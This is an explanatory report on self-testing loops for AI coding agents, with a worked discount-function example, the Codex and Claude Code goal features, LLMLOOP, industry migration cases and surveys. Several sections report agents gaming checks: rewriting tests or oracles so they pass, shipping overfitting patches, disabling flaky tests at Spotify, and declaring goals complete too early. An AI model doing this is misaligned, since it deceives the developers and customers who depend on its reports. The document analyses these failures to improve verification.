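# AI-written code in production: what self-testing loops check and what they miss

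## Background: code, tests and what counts as correct

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A user can give the agent a task and a stopping condition, usually that all the tests pass. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again until the condition is met. This cycle is a self-testing loop. Some of the resulting code enters production, the live system that customers and other programs depend on, before anyone has read it. How far people can trust this code depends on what the tests were able to show, and the terms for describing that come from software testing.

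### From an edit to a release

Programmers usually edit a separate copy of the code, called a branch, instead of changing the live system directly. They run some tests on their own machine, then open a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the branch into the main code that shows every line that would change. The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program and runs the project's tests, and a failure normally blocks the change. A colleague reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, somebody merges the branch, and the new version goes out to users, sometimes all at once and sometimes to a small group first.

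The colleague's approval is a convention, and teams enforce it through settings on the site that hosts their code. Cloud Four, a web agency, recommends settings that block a change from the production branch until someone other than its author approves it, though certain senior developers may skip this step for safe changes, such as minor updates to outside libraries. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* sets out the same rule, under the name "4-eye principle", but exempts low-risk changes that an AI has already reviewed, such as edits to documentation or configuration.

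Large projects add more stages. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process for changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After CI, a change goes through an AI review and a separate security review, and a classifier then decides whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two. A merge queue repeats the checks with the change applied to the latest main code. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and it reaches a fast release channel before the stable one. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn the feature off or restore the old code.

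An agent can now carry a change along most of this route on its own. Any coding agent can edit code and run tests. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, `/ship`, that handles the next steps. It commits the pending edits to the project's history, opens the pull request in the user's name, reviews the change and fixes the findings that the model classifies as valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, conflicts with other people's changes and reviewers' comments. It leaves out changes to files whose names look like secrets and to files that set rules, so a person has to commit those by hand.

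Companies differ on who approves code changes. At Inkitt, an online fiction publisher, an agent turns small, low-risk tasks into draft pull requests, and people review and approve them before anything merges, according to InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026). With Anthropic's Claude Ship, a set of agents for work on pull requests, a team can write a policy that lets Claude approve routine changes and reserves others for people, according to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026). The right to merge still depends on the developer's permissions and the repository's rules. The policy can also set how many people each change needs and whether the author counts as one of them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page. In the repository behind the web company Vercel's own site, sign-up flow and dashboards,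 an agent both approves and merges changes that a classifier has rated low-risk, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Changes to payments, authentication or security wait for a person.

No step between the edit and the merge technically requires a person any more. Policy determines whether one takes part, and it can be looser than a team thinks. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* points out that GitHub, the most widely used hosting site, can count a bot's approving review toward the required number of approvals. A team that wants a human involved has to require one explicitly.

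### Specification, test and oracle

Suppose a shop has the rule "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off". That sentence is a specification, a statement of what the program is meant to do, and it remains one whether or not any test covers it. The shop's code looks like this:

```
def amount_due(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.90
    return total
```

The comparison in the second line should be `>=`, "greater than or equal to". The code gives the discount only on orders above 100 euros, so a customer whose order comes to exactly 100 euros pays 100 instead of 90. The code prices every other order correctly.

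A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected result. The source of the expected result is called the oracle. Often the oracle is just a number that somebody typed into the test file, and testing doesn't guarantee that the number is right.

The first test has an order of 50 euros and an oracle of 50. The code returns 50, so the test correctly passes. The faulty and correct programs both return 50 for this order, and both return 135 for an order of 150. Tests for 50 and 150 would therefore run every line of the function, with the condition once true and once false, without revealing the fault.

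A test with an order of 100 euros also passes if its oracle is 100, because the faulty code returns 100. Someone could easily write this test by running the existing code and copying its output. The test misses the mistake, even though it uses the one input that can expose it, because the oracle is wrong. If the oracle is 90, as the shop's rule requires, the test fails.

| Order | Correct result | Faulty code returns | Oracle | Test | Fault |
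|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | passes | not triggered |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | passes | triggered, not detected |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 | fails | triggered and detected |

### Triggering and detecting a fault

The last column of the table follows a distinction that Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, state formally. Write *f* for the faulty program, *p* for the correct one and *t* for a test. Then:

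triggered(*f*, *t*) ⇔ output(*f*, *t*) ≠ output(*p*, *t*)

detected(*f*, *t*) ⇔ triggered(*f*, *t*) and output(*f*, *t*) ≠ oracle(*t*)

A test triggers the fault when the two programs' outputs differ, whatever the oracle is. At 50, both programs output 50, so the test does not trigger the fault and, by the second definition, cannot detect it. At 100, the outputs are 100 and 90, so the test triggers the fault, and detection depends only on the oracle. If the oracle is 90, the second condition (100 ≠ 90) is true and the test detects the fault, but if the oracle is 100, the condition becomes 100 ≠ 100, which is false, and the test misses it.

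A test suite triggers or detects a fault if at least one of its tests does. For a collection of faults, the suite's trigger rate is the share it triggers, and its detection rate is the share it detects. A suite made of the first two tests in the table has a trigger rate of 100% on the discount fault and a detection rate of 0%. If every oracle is right, so that oracle(*t*) always equals output(*p*, *t*), the two rates are equal. In practice, the detection rate is lower. In experiments by Hamidi and colleagues, model-written test suites triggered roughly a third of a set of hard faults but detected only 1 to 2%.

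An oracle can also be wrong in some other way. A test at 100 with an oracle of 80 fails on the faulty code, so the formula above counts it as detection, even though the test would also fail on the correct code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) excludes such tests by requiring that a test also pass on a reference program that the researchers assume is correct. This definition is better in practice because a test that fails on both faulty and correct code doesn't help a programmer find the fault.

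Both definitions need *p*, the correct program. Researchers have it because they work with tasks that come with a reference solution, but a team shipping a new feature usually does not. The team, like an agent that reads test output in a loop, sees only whether each test passed, so it cannot tell the first two rows of the table apart.

### Regression tests and the goal of a loop

Many tests are regression tests, which check that a change to a program has not altered the behaviour people expect of it. Programmers rely on them because fixing one part of a program often breaks another. But if someone bases a regression test on what the current code does, rather than on what it should do, any mistakes in that code become part of the expected behaviour.

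The test at 100 with an oracle of 100 passes as long as the discount code stays wrong. When somebody corrects the comparison to `>=`, the function returns 90, the test fails, and a programmer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses the term "fault-enforcing" for tests like this, which pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code.

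This matters more in a self-testing loop than it does for a human programmer, because the goal that tells the loop when to stop is usually defined by the tests, not the specification. If the goal is "all tests pass" and the suite consists of the first two tests in the table, the faulty discount code meets the goal before the agent does anything. Correcting the comparison would then move the agent away from the goal.

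### Plausible patches

A patch is a change meant to repair a fault. Researchers who study automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, but reserve "correct" for a stricter standard. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains that a complete formal statement of what a program should do is rarely available, so repair tools work from tests, which describe the intended behaviour only in part. A patch can therefore pass every test in a suite and still fail a new one. *ComPass* (2026) counts a plausible patch as correct only if it also behaves the same as the fix the developers intended. A plausible patch that behaves differently overfits, meaning that it suits the particular tests but not the underlying problem.

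Suppose the shop now has good tests for its discount code: an order of 50 euros with an oracle of 50, one of 100 with an oracle of 90, and one of 150 with an oracle of 135. The second test fails. An agent could repair the code correctly by writing `total >= 100`, or it could write `total > 99`. All three tests pass either way, so both patches are plausible, and a loop that aims only to pass the tests would stop at whichever came first. With `total > 99`, a customer who orders 99.50 euros' worth of goods pays 89.55 because of a discount the shop never offered.

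Real cases are similar but harder to spot. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark that compares coding agents on repair tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task has at least one test that fails before the repair and should pass after it (in the shop's case, the test at 100) and, where available, tests that already passed and should still pass (the ones at 50 and 150). One task came from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy refused to create the point (1, 2) and wrongly reported imaginary coordinates, because its check for an imaginary part came out positive for every number. The SymPy developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would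 now also accept points with imaginary coordinates in that mode, which the check was there to prevent. None of the benchmark's tests for that task tried such a point.

### What "unverified" means

Code is unverified when nobody has established that it meets its specification, however many checks it has passed. Software engineers often use "verification" more loosely. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026), for instance, treats it as the way agents check their work before they respond. The signals it lists include type checkers (which catch errors such as text where a number belongs), linters (which flag suspicious constructions), tests and runtime errors. These checks are useful, but the faulty discount function gets through all of them. Its types are correct, a linter would flag nothing, it never crashes, and the CI run passes with the first two tests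 from the table.

The code might well get through human review too. A colleague who sees `total > 100` without the shop's rule at hand has no reason to object. During Vercel's trial of automatic merging, the one rollback that followed from an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had rated the change high-risk, so it went to a person, who reviewed, approved and merged it. The value of an approval depends on what the reviewer compared the code with.

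Osmani (2026) observes in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that unit tests, which exercise one function at a time, can all pass while the feature those functions belong to is broken. For example, the checkout page would still overcharge customers if it never called the corrected `amount_due`.

Unverified code can still be correct. A discount function with `>=` and a single test at 50 is correct, but until someone compares it with the rule, it is as unverified as the faulty version. That comparison takes a few seconds for four lines of code, but for a change that touches dozens of files it can take longer than writing the change did. The specification may also be incomplete or exist only in somebody's head. Even the shop's sentence leaves open whether delivery charges count toward the 100 euros and how to round 10% off an order of 100.05. The code has to handle such orders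 somehow, but no test can have a correct oracle for them until the shop decides.

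## How a self-testing loop works, from the goal to "done"

Suppose a customer complains that she got no discount on an order of exactly 100 euros. A developer at the shop gives the complaint to a coding agent and sets the goal that all the pricing tests pass. Two loops then run, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it reports back. The outer loop checks whether the work meets the goal and, if it doesn't, has the model continue.

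### The inner and outer loops

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the inner loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user, which ends the turn. A turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

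The turn ends when the model writes that message, whatever state the code is in. With an outer loop, the harness then inspects the result and may continue the same session, start a fresh one or pass the task to another machine. Ronacher (2026) explains this in *The Coming Loop* but is sceptical about using such loops for code meant to last.

Put together, the two loops look roughly like this:

```
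history = [goal]
while not over_limit():                  # outer loop
    while True:                          # inner loop, one turn
        reply = model(history)
        history.append(reply)
        if is_final_message(reply):
            break
        history.append(run_tool(reply))  # read, edit or run tests
    verdict, reason = judge(goal, history)
    if verdict == "met":
        return "done"
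    history.append(reason)
return "stopped at the limit"
```

The `judge` can be a test command, a second model or the agent itself. This program doesn't require the model to reproduce a fault before editing, or even to run the tests. The model chooses the order of its tool calls, so whether it works in a careful order depends on its training and the developer's instructions.

### A repair, step by step

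The loop starts with the text of the goal. Codex uses this text as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. Claude Code also takes the completion condition as its first instruction, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. Anything the developer leaves out of the goal, such as the customer's complaint, is therefore missing from both the instructions and the check.

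The model then inspects the code by requesting searches and files, and the harness adds the results to the conversation. The model may never open the document that contains the shop's rule. It can also lose what it has read, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction in Claude Code can lose important details. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends naming the files, documents and logs that the agent must read first, and having it keep a short progress log.

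To reproduce the fault, the model turns the customer's complaint into something it can run, ideally the test with an order of 100 and an expected result of 90, which fails on the current code. If the model skips this step, or sets the expected result to 100 and the test passes, a later pass won't show that the edit fixed the customer's problem.

The model now uses the failing test and the code to produce a changed file. The result may be only a plausible patch, such as `total > 99`. An agent may also change the test instead of the code, unless something prevents it.

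Next the model runs the test command and gets back the printed output and an exit code, a number that other programs use to check how the command ended. Zero means success and anything else usually means failure. The model might run only the test it has been working on and miss another one that the edit broke. A failure might also have nothing to do with the edit, for example if a library is missing or the command times out.

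The harness adds the test output to the conversation, perhaps a line such as "expected 90, got 100", and the model tries again. This line helps the model find the fault, but it also reveals the answer to that test, so the model can write code that produces 90 without implementing the rule behind it.

Retries are useful only while they produce something new. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same command running repeatedly with the same result as a classic sign of a stuck loop, and suggests stopping when a third attempt brings no change from the second. Eventually the model writes its final message, and the outer loop accepts or rejects it.

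### From Ralph scripts to /goal

Developers built the first widely used outer loops themselves, as short scripts. They called the method the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, or Ralph for short, and the programmer Geoffrey Huntley popularised it. Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, gives an example that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
while true; do
    run_agent prompt.md > progress.txt
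    if grep -q "COMPLETE" progress.txt; then break; fi
done
```

The script starts the agent, saves its output and searches it for an agreed word. If the word is there, the loop ends. Otherwise, the script starts the agent again. The script contains no test, so an agent that prints the word too early ends the loop, and an agent that never prints it keeps the loop going until somebody stops it.

In the full version of a self-testing loop, a person, often with an AI's help, first splits the work into small tasks with clear pass-or-fail criteria. In each round, the agent takes one unfinished task, writes the code and runs the tests and other checks. If they pass, it commits the change and marks the task as done. The loop ends when no tasks are left or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

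Each round starts with an empty conversation, which keeps old material from filling the context window. The agent gets information about earlier rounds only from files: the project's commit history, a progress log, the task list and a file of notes, usually `AGENTS.md`. Mistakes in those files can therefore affect later rounds. For example, if one round wrongly marks the discount task as done, later rounds skip it.

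In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built outer loops into their agents. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to the command-line version of Codex on 30 April, and Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it "their own version of the Ralph loop". Anthropic released a `/goal` command for Claude Code in the week of 11 to 15 May (Anthropic, 2026). The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that OpenAI made its command, previously experimental, generally available on 21 May.

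A developer can now type one line instead of writing a script, for example `/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`. Both commands normally continue the same conversation instead of starting an empty one, so the agent has its failed attempts in context. However, this makes long runs more dependent on compaction. The commands also made loops more common outside hobby projects. Osmani recalls that he and others had mostly tried Ralph loops on personal projects, where a failure did little harm.

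### Who decides that the work is done

In Codex, the agent that does the work also decides when it has finished. OpenAI writes that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", and describes a goal as a background task that the user doesn't need to monitor. According to patleeman's reading of the source code in *Codex /goal Implementation* (2026), the model has a tool for marking the goal complete, but only the user and the harness can pause or resume the goal or change its status when the budget runs out. In later code, the model can also mark a goal as blocked (60ke, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*).

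*Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a completion audit that Codex's instructions require before the model marks a goal complete. The model must compare the objective with the evidence, and passing tests alone do not count as proof. This sensible rule would require the agent to look for evidence about an order of 100 euros if the goal mentioned one. But the same model carries out the audit, with the same understanding of the task that it had when it wrote the code. Vaughan also describes a known fault in which compaction drops the audit instructions and the agent then closes the goal too early.

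In Claude Code, a second model decides whether the goal has been met. After each turn, the harness sends the goal and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. The default is Anthropic's Haiku when the user connects through Anthropic's own service. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance. "Met" ends the run. "Impossible" also ends it, but the harness records the goal as failed. If a test command or a helper agent is still running in the background, the harness postpones the evaluation.

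The evaluator doesn't run commands or open files. It can judge only what the working agent has put in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to write a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate. Suppose the agent runs the pricing tests, gets a pass, and then tidies up the discount function without rerunning them. The passing result in the conversation is now for an earlier version of the code. A careful evaluator could notice this from the order of events and ask for another run.

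The evaluator behind `/goal` is a second model that checks the agent's claim to have finished. It compares the conversation with the rules in the goal but does not assess whether the work is good. Osmani recommends that one agent draft a change and another verify it, and adds that the evaluator does not fill the verifier's role.

A test command's exit code can also determine whether the work is done. Claude Code supports this through a Stop hook, a script that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to finish. The script can run the test suite on the current files, which avoids relying on an outdated result in the conversation, and send the agent back to work if a test fails. A pass is only as reliable as the tests, though, and the script can enforce other requirements, such as leaving certain files alone, only if somebody writes a check for each.

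The script normally has to exit with code 2 to keep the agent working, but many test tools report failure with code 1. According to Anthropic, Claude Code treats most codes other than 0 and 2 as an error in the hook itself and lets the action proceed. If a developer connects the test command directly, the loop could therefore stop while tests are still failing. A short script that turns any test failure into a 2 fixes this. Claude Code also has an experimental kind of hook in which a model can open files and run commands before it decides, but for production work Anthropic recommends hooks that run ordinary commands.

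| Judge | Example | What it judges from | Runs the tests itself? | How it can wrongly accept the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code of a test command | Stop hook with a script | The current code | Yes | The tests miss the fault |
| Second model | `/goal` in Claude Code | The conversation | No | The conversation contains an outdated or misleading result |
| The agent's own report | `/goal` in Codex, the short Ralph script | Whatever the agent has read or run | It can, but may not | The agent misjudges its own work |

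A run can also end without meeting its goal. A Codex goal can have a budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The harness counts the tokens and, when they run out, tells the model to wrap up and summarise. It then records the goal as limited by its budget rather than complete. If the user interrupts, the harness pauses the goal. If the model uses no tools during an automatic turn, the harness doesn't start another by itself, which keeps the conversation from repeating without progress, according to patleeman.

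Claude Code has a similar rule for several turns in a row without tool use. It also drops the goal after errors that a person has to fix, such as a failed login, an empty credit balance, an unavailable model or a conversation that is still too long after compaction. It retries or pauses after other errors. Anthropic suggests capping the length of a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. Claude reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the run has reached the limit.

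In Codex, the harness therefore keeps the count for the limit, while in Claude Code this kind of limit depends on how a model reads the conversation. The Claude Code result is also harder to interpret, because the evaluator has no verdict for "out of turns". The condition "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" can count as met while tests are still failing, so a developer has to read the evaluator's reason to find out which part was met.

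### LLMLOOP, a loop with fixed steps

Codex and Claude Code leave most of the order of work to the model. LLMLOOP, a research tool for Java programs, fixes it in advance, which makes it possible to see what each check contributes. Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, published the tool in March 2026. It has five loops, and each repeats until its check passes or it runs out of attempts:

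1. The tool compiles the code, which means translating it into a form the computer can run, and sends the model the type and location of each error. It repeats this step after every later change to the code.
2. It runs any tests that the user supplied and sends back the failures. It assumes that these tests are correct, so the model may change only the code.
3. A linter called PMD looks for flaws such as unused variables and empty error handlers, and the model fixes what it finds.
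4. The model, or a separate test generator called EvoSuite, writes additional tests. If one of the model's tests fails, the model may change the code, the test or both.
5. A tool called PIT plants small errors in the code, a method known as mutation testing. The model then improves the generated tests to catch errors they missed.

If errors persist, LLMLOOP raises the model's temperature in steps of 0.1. A higher temperature makes the output vary more, so the model is more likely to produce something different.

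The second and fourth loops treat a disagreement between code and test differently. Suppose the shop's developer supplies the test with an order of 100 and an oracle of 90. In the second loop, the test fails and the model has to change the code. If the model wrote the same test in the fourth loop, it could correct the comparison to `>=`, or it could decide that the test was mistaken and change the oracle to 100. Either change makes the test pass. In Ravi and colleagues' LLMLOOP, the model judges whether a failing test has exposed a bug in the code or is itself mistaken, and there is no independent check on that decision.

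The fifth loop can then make a wrong decision harder to undo. Mutation tools commonly plant small errors, such as changing `>` to `>=`. In the faulty discount function, that change is the correct repair. Tests at 50 and 150 pass with either version, so the tool would report a gap in the tests. The only test that passes on the current code and fails on the altered version is an order of 100 with an expected result of 100. If the model added that test, the suite's mutation score would improve, but the test would fail when someone later fixed the fault.

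To measure the gains, Ravi and colleagues ran LLMLOOP ten times on each of 164 Java exercises from the HumanEval-X benchmark, with up to five attempts per loop. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The second loop used the example tests that came with each exercise. A separate set of tests, hidden until the end, determined whether a solution counted as correct.

| Stage | Exercises solved, average of ten runs | Gain |
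|---|---|---|
| One attempt without loops | 117.5 | |
| After compilation | 125.3 | +7.8 |
| After the supplied tests | 130.4 | +5.1 |
| After the linter | 130.5 | +0.1 |
| After the model's own tests and mutation testing | 132.5 | +2.0 |
| After EvoSuite's tests and mutation testing | 132.6 | +0.1 |

The average share of exercises solved rose from 71.65% to 80.85%. More than half of this gain came from getting the code to compile, and most of the rest came from tests the model did not write. The model's own tests added two exercises, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of about three exercises. EvoSuite's tests added almost nothing, as Ravi and colleagues expected, because EvoSuite takes its oracles (the results its tests check for) from what the code already does.

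The difference was larger across all ten runs. LLMLOOP solved 148 exercises (90.24%) at least once, compared with 125 (76.22%) for single attempts without loops. An average run with the loops solved only about 133, so success on some exercises varied from run to run.

These results are good evidence that feedback helps, because the loop had no access to the tests used for scoring. They are weaker evidence of how much it would help today, because the exercises are short functions with written descriptions, and a current model would probably make fewer compilation errors to begin with. Ravi and colleagues also left the quality of the generated tests for future work, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model resolved a conflict between the code and a test by changing the wrong one.

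### What a goal leaves unchecked

In `/goal`, the developer's wording replaces LLMLOOP's fixed sequence of checks. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* contrasts a weak goal, "Implement the plan in this Markdown file," with a strong one, which is to port a library to another programming language while keeping its public interface compatible. The work is ready for review when the original unit tests pass and the agent has documented the differences.

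The plan in the weak goal may be detailed, but the goal gives no way to prove that the agent built what the plan describes. The judge has to decide which parts of the plan are requirements and what would count as evidence for each, and its decisions could differ between runs. The strong goal uses tests that people wrote before the agent started, for a program that already worked. This is close to LLMLOOP's second loop. The agent could still get wrong anything those tests don't exercise, such as how the library handles an unusual input or how much memory it uses.

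Anthropic recommends that the goal include a measurable end state, a way for Claude to prove it has reached that state, and any constraints on what must not change along the way. Osmani gives an example for a website dashboard. The agent should change how the page loads its data until Lighthouse, a tool that measures web page quality, gives it a performance score of at least 92 and the main content appears in under 1.8 seconds. Lighthouse's output has to show both results. The agent must not change the public interface of certain functions, and every turn has to improve at least one measurement. The run ends after two turns without improvement or ten turns in total.

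An evaluator can check most of this from the conversation. Osmani's example of a vague goal, "keep going until this UI design is good", gives it no standard to check against, so the run ends when a model judges the design good enough. The precise goal still doesn't cover every problem. A dashboard could score 92 and still show yesterday's figures, or load quickly on a desktop computer but slowly on a phone.

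Even the companies' own short examples leave much unspecified. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* suggests "Finish the migration and keep tests green", which includes a check for the tests but none for whether the migration is finished. Another OpenAI example asks Codex to make the home page load and be ready for use in under one second. An agent could achieve that by removing half the page, because the goal doesn't require keeping its content.

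A goal can also be too broad for one run. OpenAI recommends one objective and one stopping condition, and advises against using a goal for a list of unrelated jobs. The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar view after using Codex to look for bugs in widely used open-source software, including the Rust programming language. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company found real faults this way, but that good results required the right prompt, scope and number of outcomes per run.

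For the shop, "fix the discount" would be a vague goal. A better one would specify that orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off, and require tests at 99.99, 100 and 150 euros with expected results of 99.99, 90 and 135. It would also include the command that runs the tests, an instruction to leave existing tests alone and a limit of ten turns. Neither the original `total > 100` nor the patch with `total > 99` would pass. A function that rounds every price to the nearest ten cents would also fail, because it would charge 100 euros for the order of 99.99. But a function that rounds only discounted prices that way would pass all three tests.

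## What the loops are used for and how much of their code ships unread

The discount repair is one small change in one program. Companies get more out of self-testing loops when they need the same change in many places, or when small faults arrive faster than people can fix them. They mainly use the loops to carry out routine migrations across many repositories, work through queues of reported bugs, fix errors found in production logs, and patch security flaws.

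### Migrations at Spotify

A migration replaces something that many programs share, such as an outdated library. Each edit is usually simple, but a large company may need to make it in thousands of places. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025) describes how coding agents write these changes for Fleet Management, the company's system for maintaining software in bulk.

The agents work without direct supervision. Each one gets a prompt and a codebase, and can edit files and call a set of checks. It runs in a container with few programs and almost no access to other systems. Separate software pushes the code, interacts with users on Slack and manages prompt writing. Spotify limits the agents because it believes less flexibility makes them more predictable.

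The agents get feedback from verifiers, small programs that format the code, build it or run its tests. The system chooses verifiers based on the files it finds. A `pom.xml` file, for example, activates the verifier for Maven, a Java build tool. The agent sees only a general tool for checking its work, not how that tool works. When a check fails, the verifier returns only the most relevant error messages to save space in the context window. All relevant verifiers run again before the pull request opens, using the Stop hook in Claude Code. If one fails, the user gets an error message instead of a pull request.

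A second model then compares the original prompt with the lines that the agent changed. Spotify added this judge because some agents went beyond the prompt, for example by restructuring code or switching off unreliable tests. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself in half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight without an acceptable change. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so some vetoes may have been mistakes.

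Spotify worries about three kinds of failure. In the mildest, the agent produces no pull request and somebody has to make the change by hand. A pull request that fails in CI is more frustrating, because an engineer must decide whether to finish half-broken code. The most serious failure, in Spotify's view, is a change that passes CI but is functionally wrong. Such changes are hard to spot in review when a migration covers thousands of components, and they can break production after a merge. Spotify attributes the second and third kinds to missing tests, agents that go beyond the prompt, and agents that can't work out how to run the builds and tests.

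The verifiers mostly prevent the second kind of failure. The judge can stop some failures of the third kind, such as when an agent disables a test. But a change can follow the prompt and still alter how an untested component behaves, and a judge that sees only the prompt and the edited lines could easily approve it. Spotify gives no rate for this failure. Its verifiers also ran only on Linux, so it had no suitable ones for its iPhone apps.

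AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, gives more recent figures for A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older people. Agents have built its Grace platform since the first commit, and it went into production in November 2025. Over ten months, the team opened 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822 (81%), with the help of a ten-stage review by several agents. The 81% is the share the team accepted, so it doesn't settle the question Spotify left open either.

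### Bug queues, production logs and security patches

With a bug queue, the agent starts from a ticket that describes a fault. Ideally, the loop runs a test that reproduces the fault along with the project's existing tests, and a person reviews the resulting pull request. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that Atlassian tried this with people in the loop on more than 600 real issues from Jira, its issue tracker, in a month. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* reports that agents in three teams at Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, take a bug report as far as a draft pull request. The agents also generate tests, so the reviewer has to check whether those tests match the ticket as well as whether the code passes them.

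When an agent repairs a bug from production logs, it starts with an error message rather than a description of what should have happened, so it first has to work out the cause. It can then turn the failed request into a test and, after the release, check whether the error returns. But the error would also disappear from the log if the patch merely suppressed the message, so a person should review the diagnosis as well as the code.

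AI is weak at diagnosing the causes of software issues. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 93% of engineering leaders in one survey said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's cause. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, a debugging company, and InfoQ covers it in *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Companies are automating diagnosis anyway. InfoQ lists a talk by two Netflix engineers about using Claude and graph databases to sort incidents, find their causes and build "self-healing systems".

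The most direct way to check a security patch is to rerun an attack that worked before the change and confirm that it now fails, while the ordinary tests still pass. This covers only one way of exploiting the vulnerability, and an attacker may find another, so people still tend to review security patches. Vercel, for example, excludes security changes from its automatic merges. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Harjot Gill, the head of the code review company CodeRabbit, would send changes to authorization rules to an engineer who owns that area. But Gill also says that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

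### What engineers and their managers report

The Undo survey gives the most direct estimate of how much code ships before it is understood. Its respondents said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineering teams fully understand it. Coleman Parkes conducted the survey in July and August 2026 among 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Stokel-Walker reports that 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten had seen code reach production with serious defects, poor optimization or faults that the tests missed.

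The 35% is hard to interpret. Managers were estimating what their engineers understand, which few companies record, and "fully comprehended" is a high standard for any large program. Without the same figure for code that people wrote, it's impossible to say how much of the problem comes from AI. Undo also sells tools for finding the causes of failures, so it benefits from a large number.

In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 people in the US and Europe, including engineers and engineering leaders. Kerner reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed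 its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system.

So a manual review doesn't necessarily mean that somebody has read the code closely. This helps reconcile the LeadDev result with New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), in which 62% of technology leaders said their teams confidently ship AI-generated code without line-by-line manual verification. A quick look at a pull request could count as a manual review in the first survey and as no line-by-line check in the second. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, also advertises "78% more incidents", but it found that 78% of respondents reported more incidents, not that incidents rose by 78%.

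Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers about their own habits. Its *2026 State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) dates the fieldwork to October 2025. According to LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing. The rest may usually check it, and a colleague may still read it before the merge, so the result is a better measure of individual caution than of how much unread code reaches production.

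Other surveys mainly show how widespread AI-generated code is. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026), a November TechRadar article, covers a study that found verification "has not kept pace". The study's headline finding is about the use of AI, though, and a team can read all of its AI-generated code before shipping it. Sauce Labs (2026), a testing company, surveyed 400 US executives and engineering leaders and found that 83% of their organizations run production code that is more than 10% AI-generated.

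Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a result on incidents similar to Undo's. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026 for Qodo, which sells code review tools. One in four said AI-generated code had directly caused a complete outage at their organization. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), a survey of 200 leaders of operations teams, reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production even after passing quality checks.

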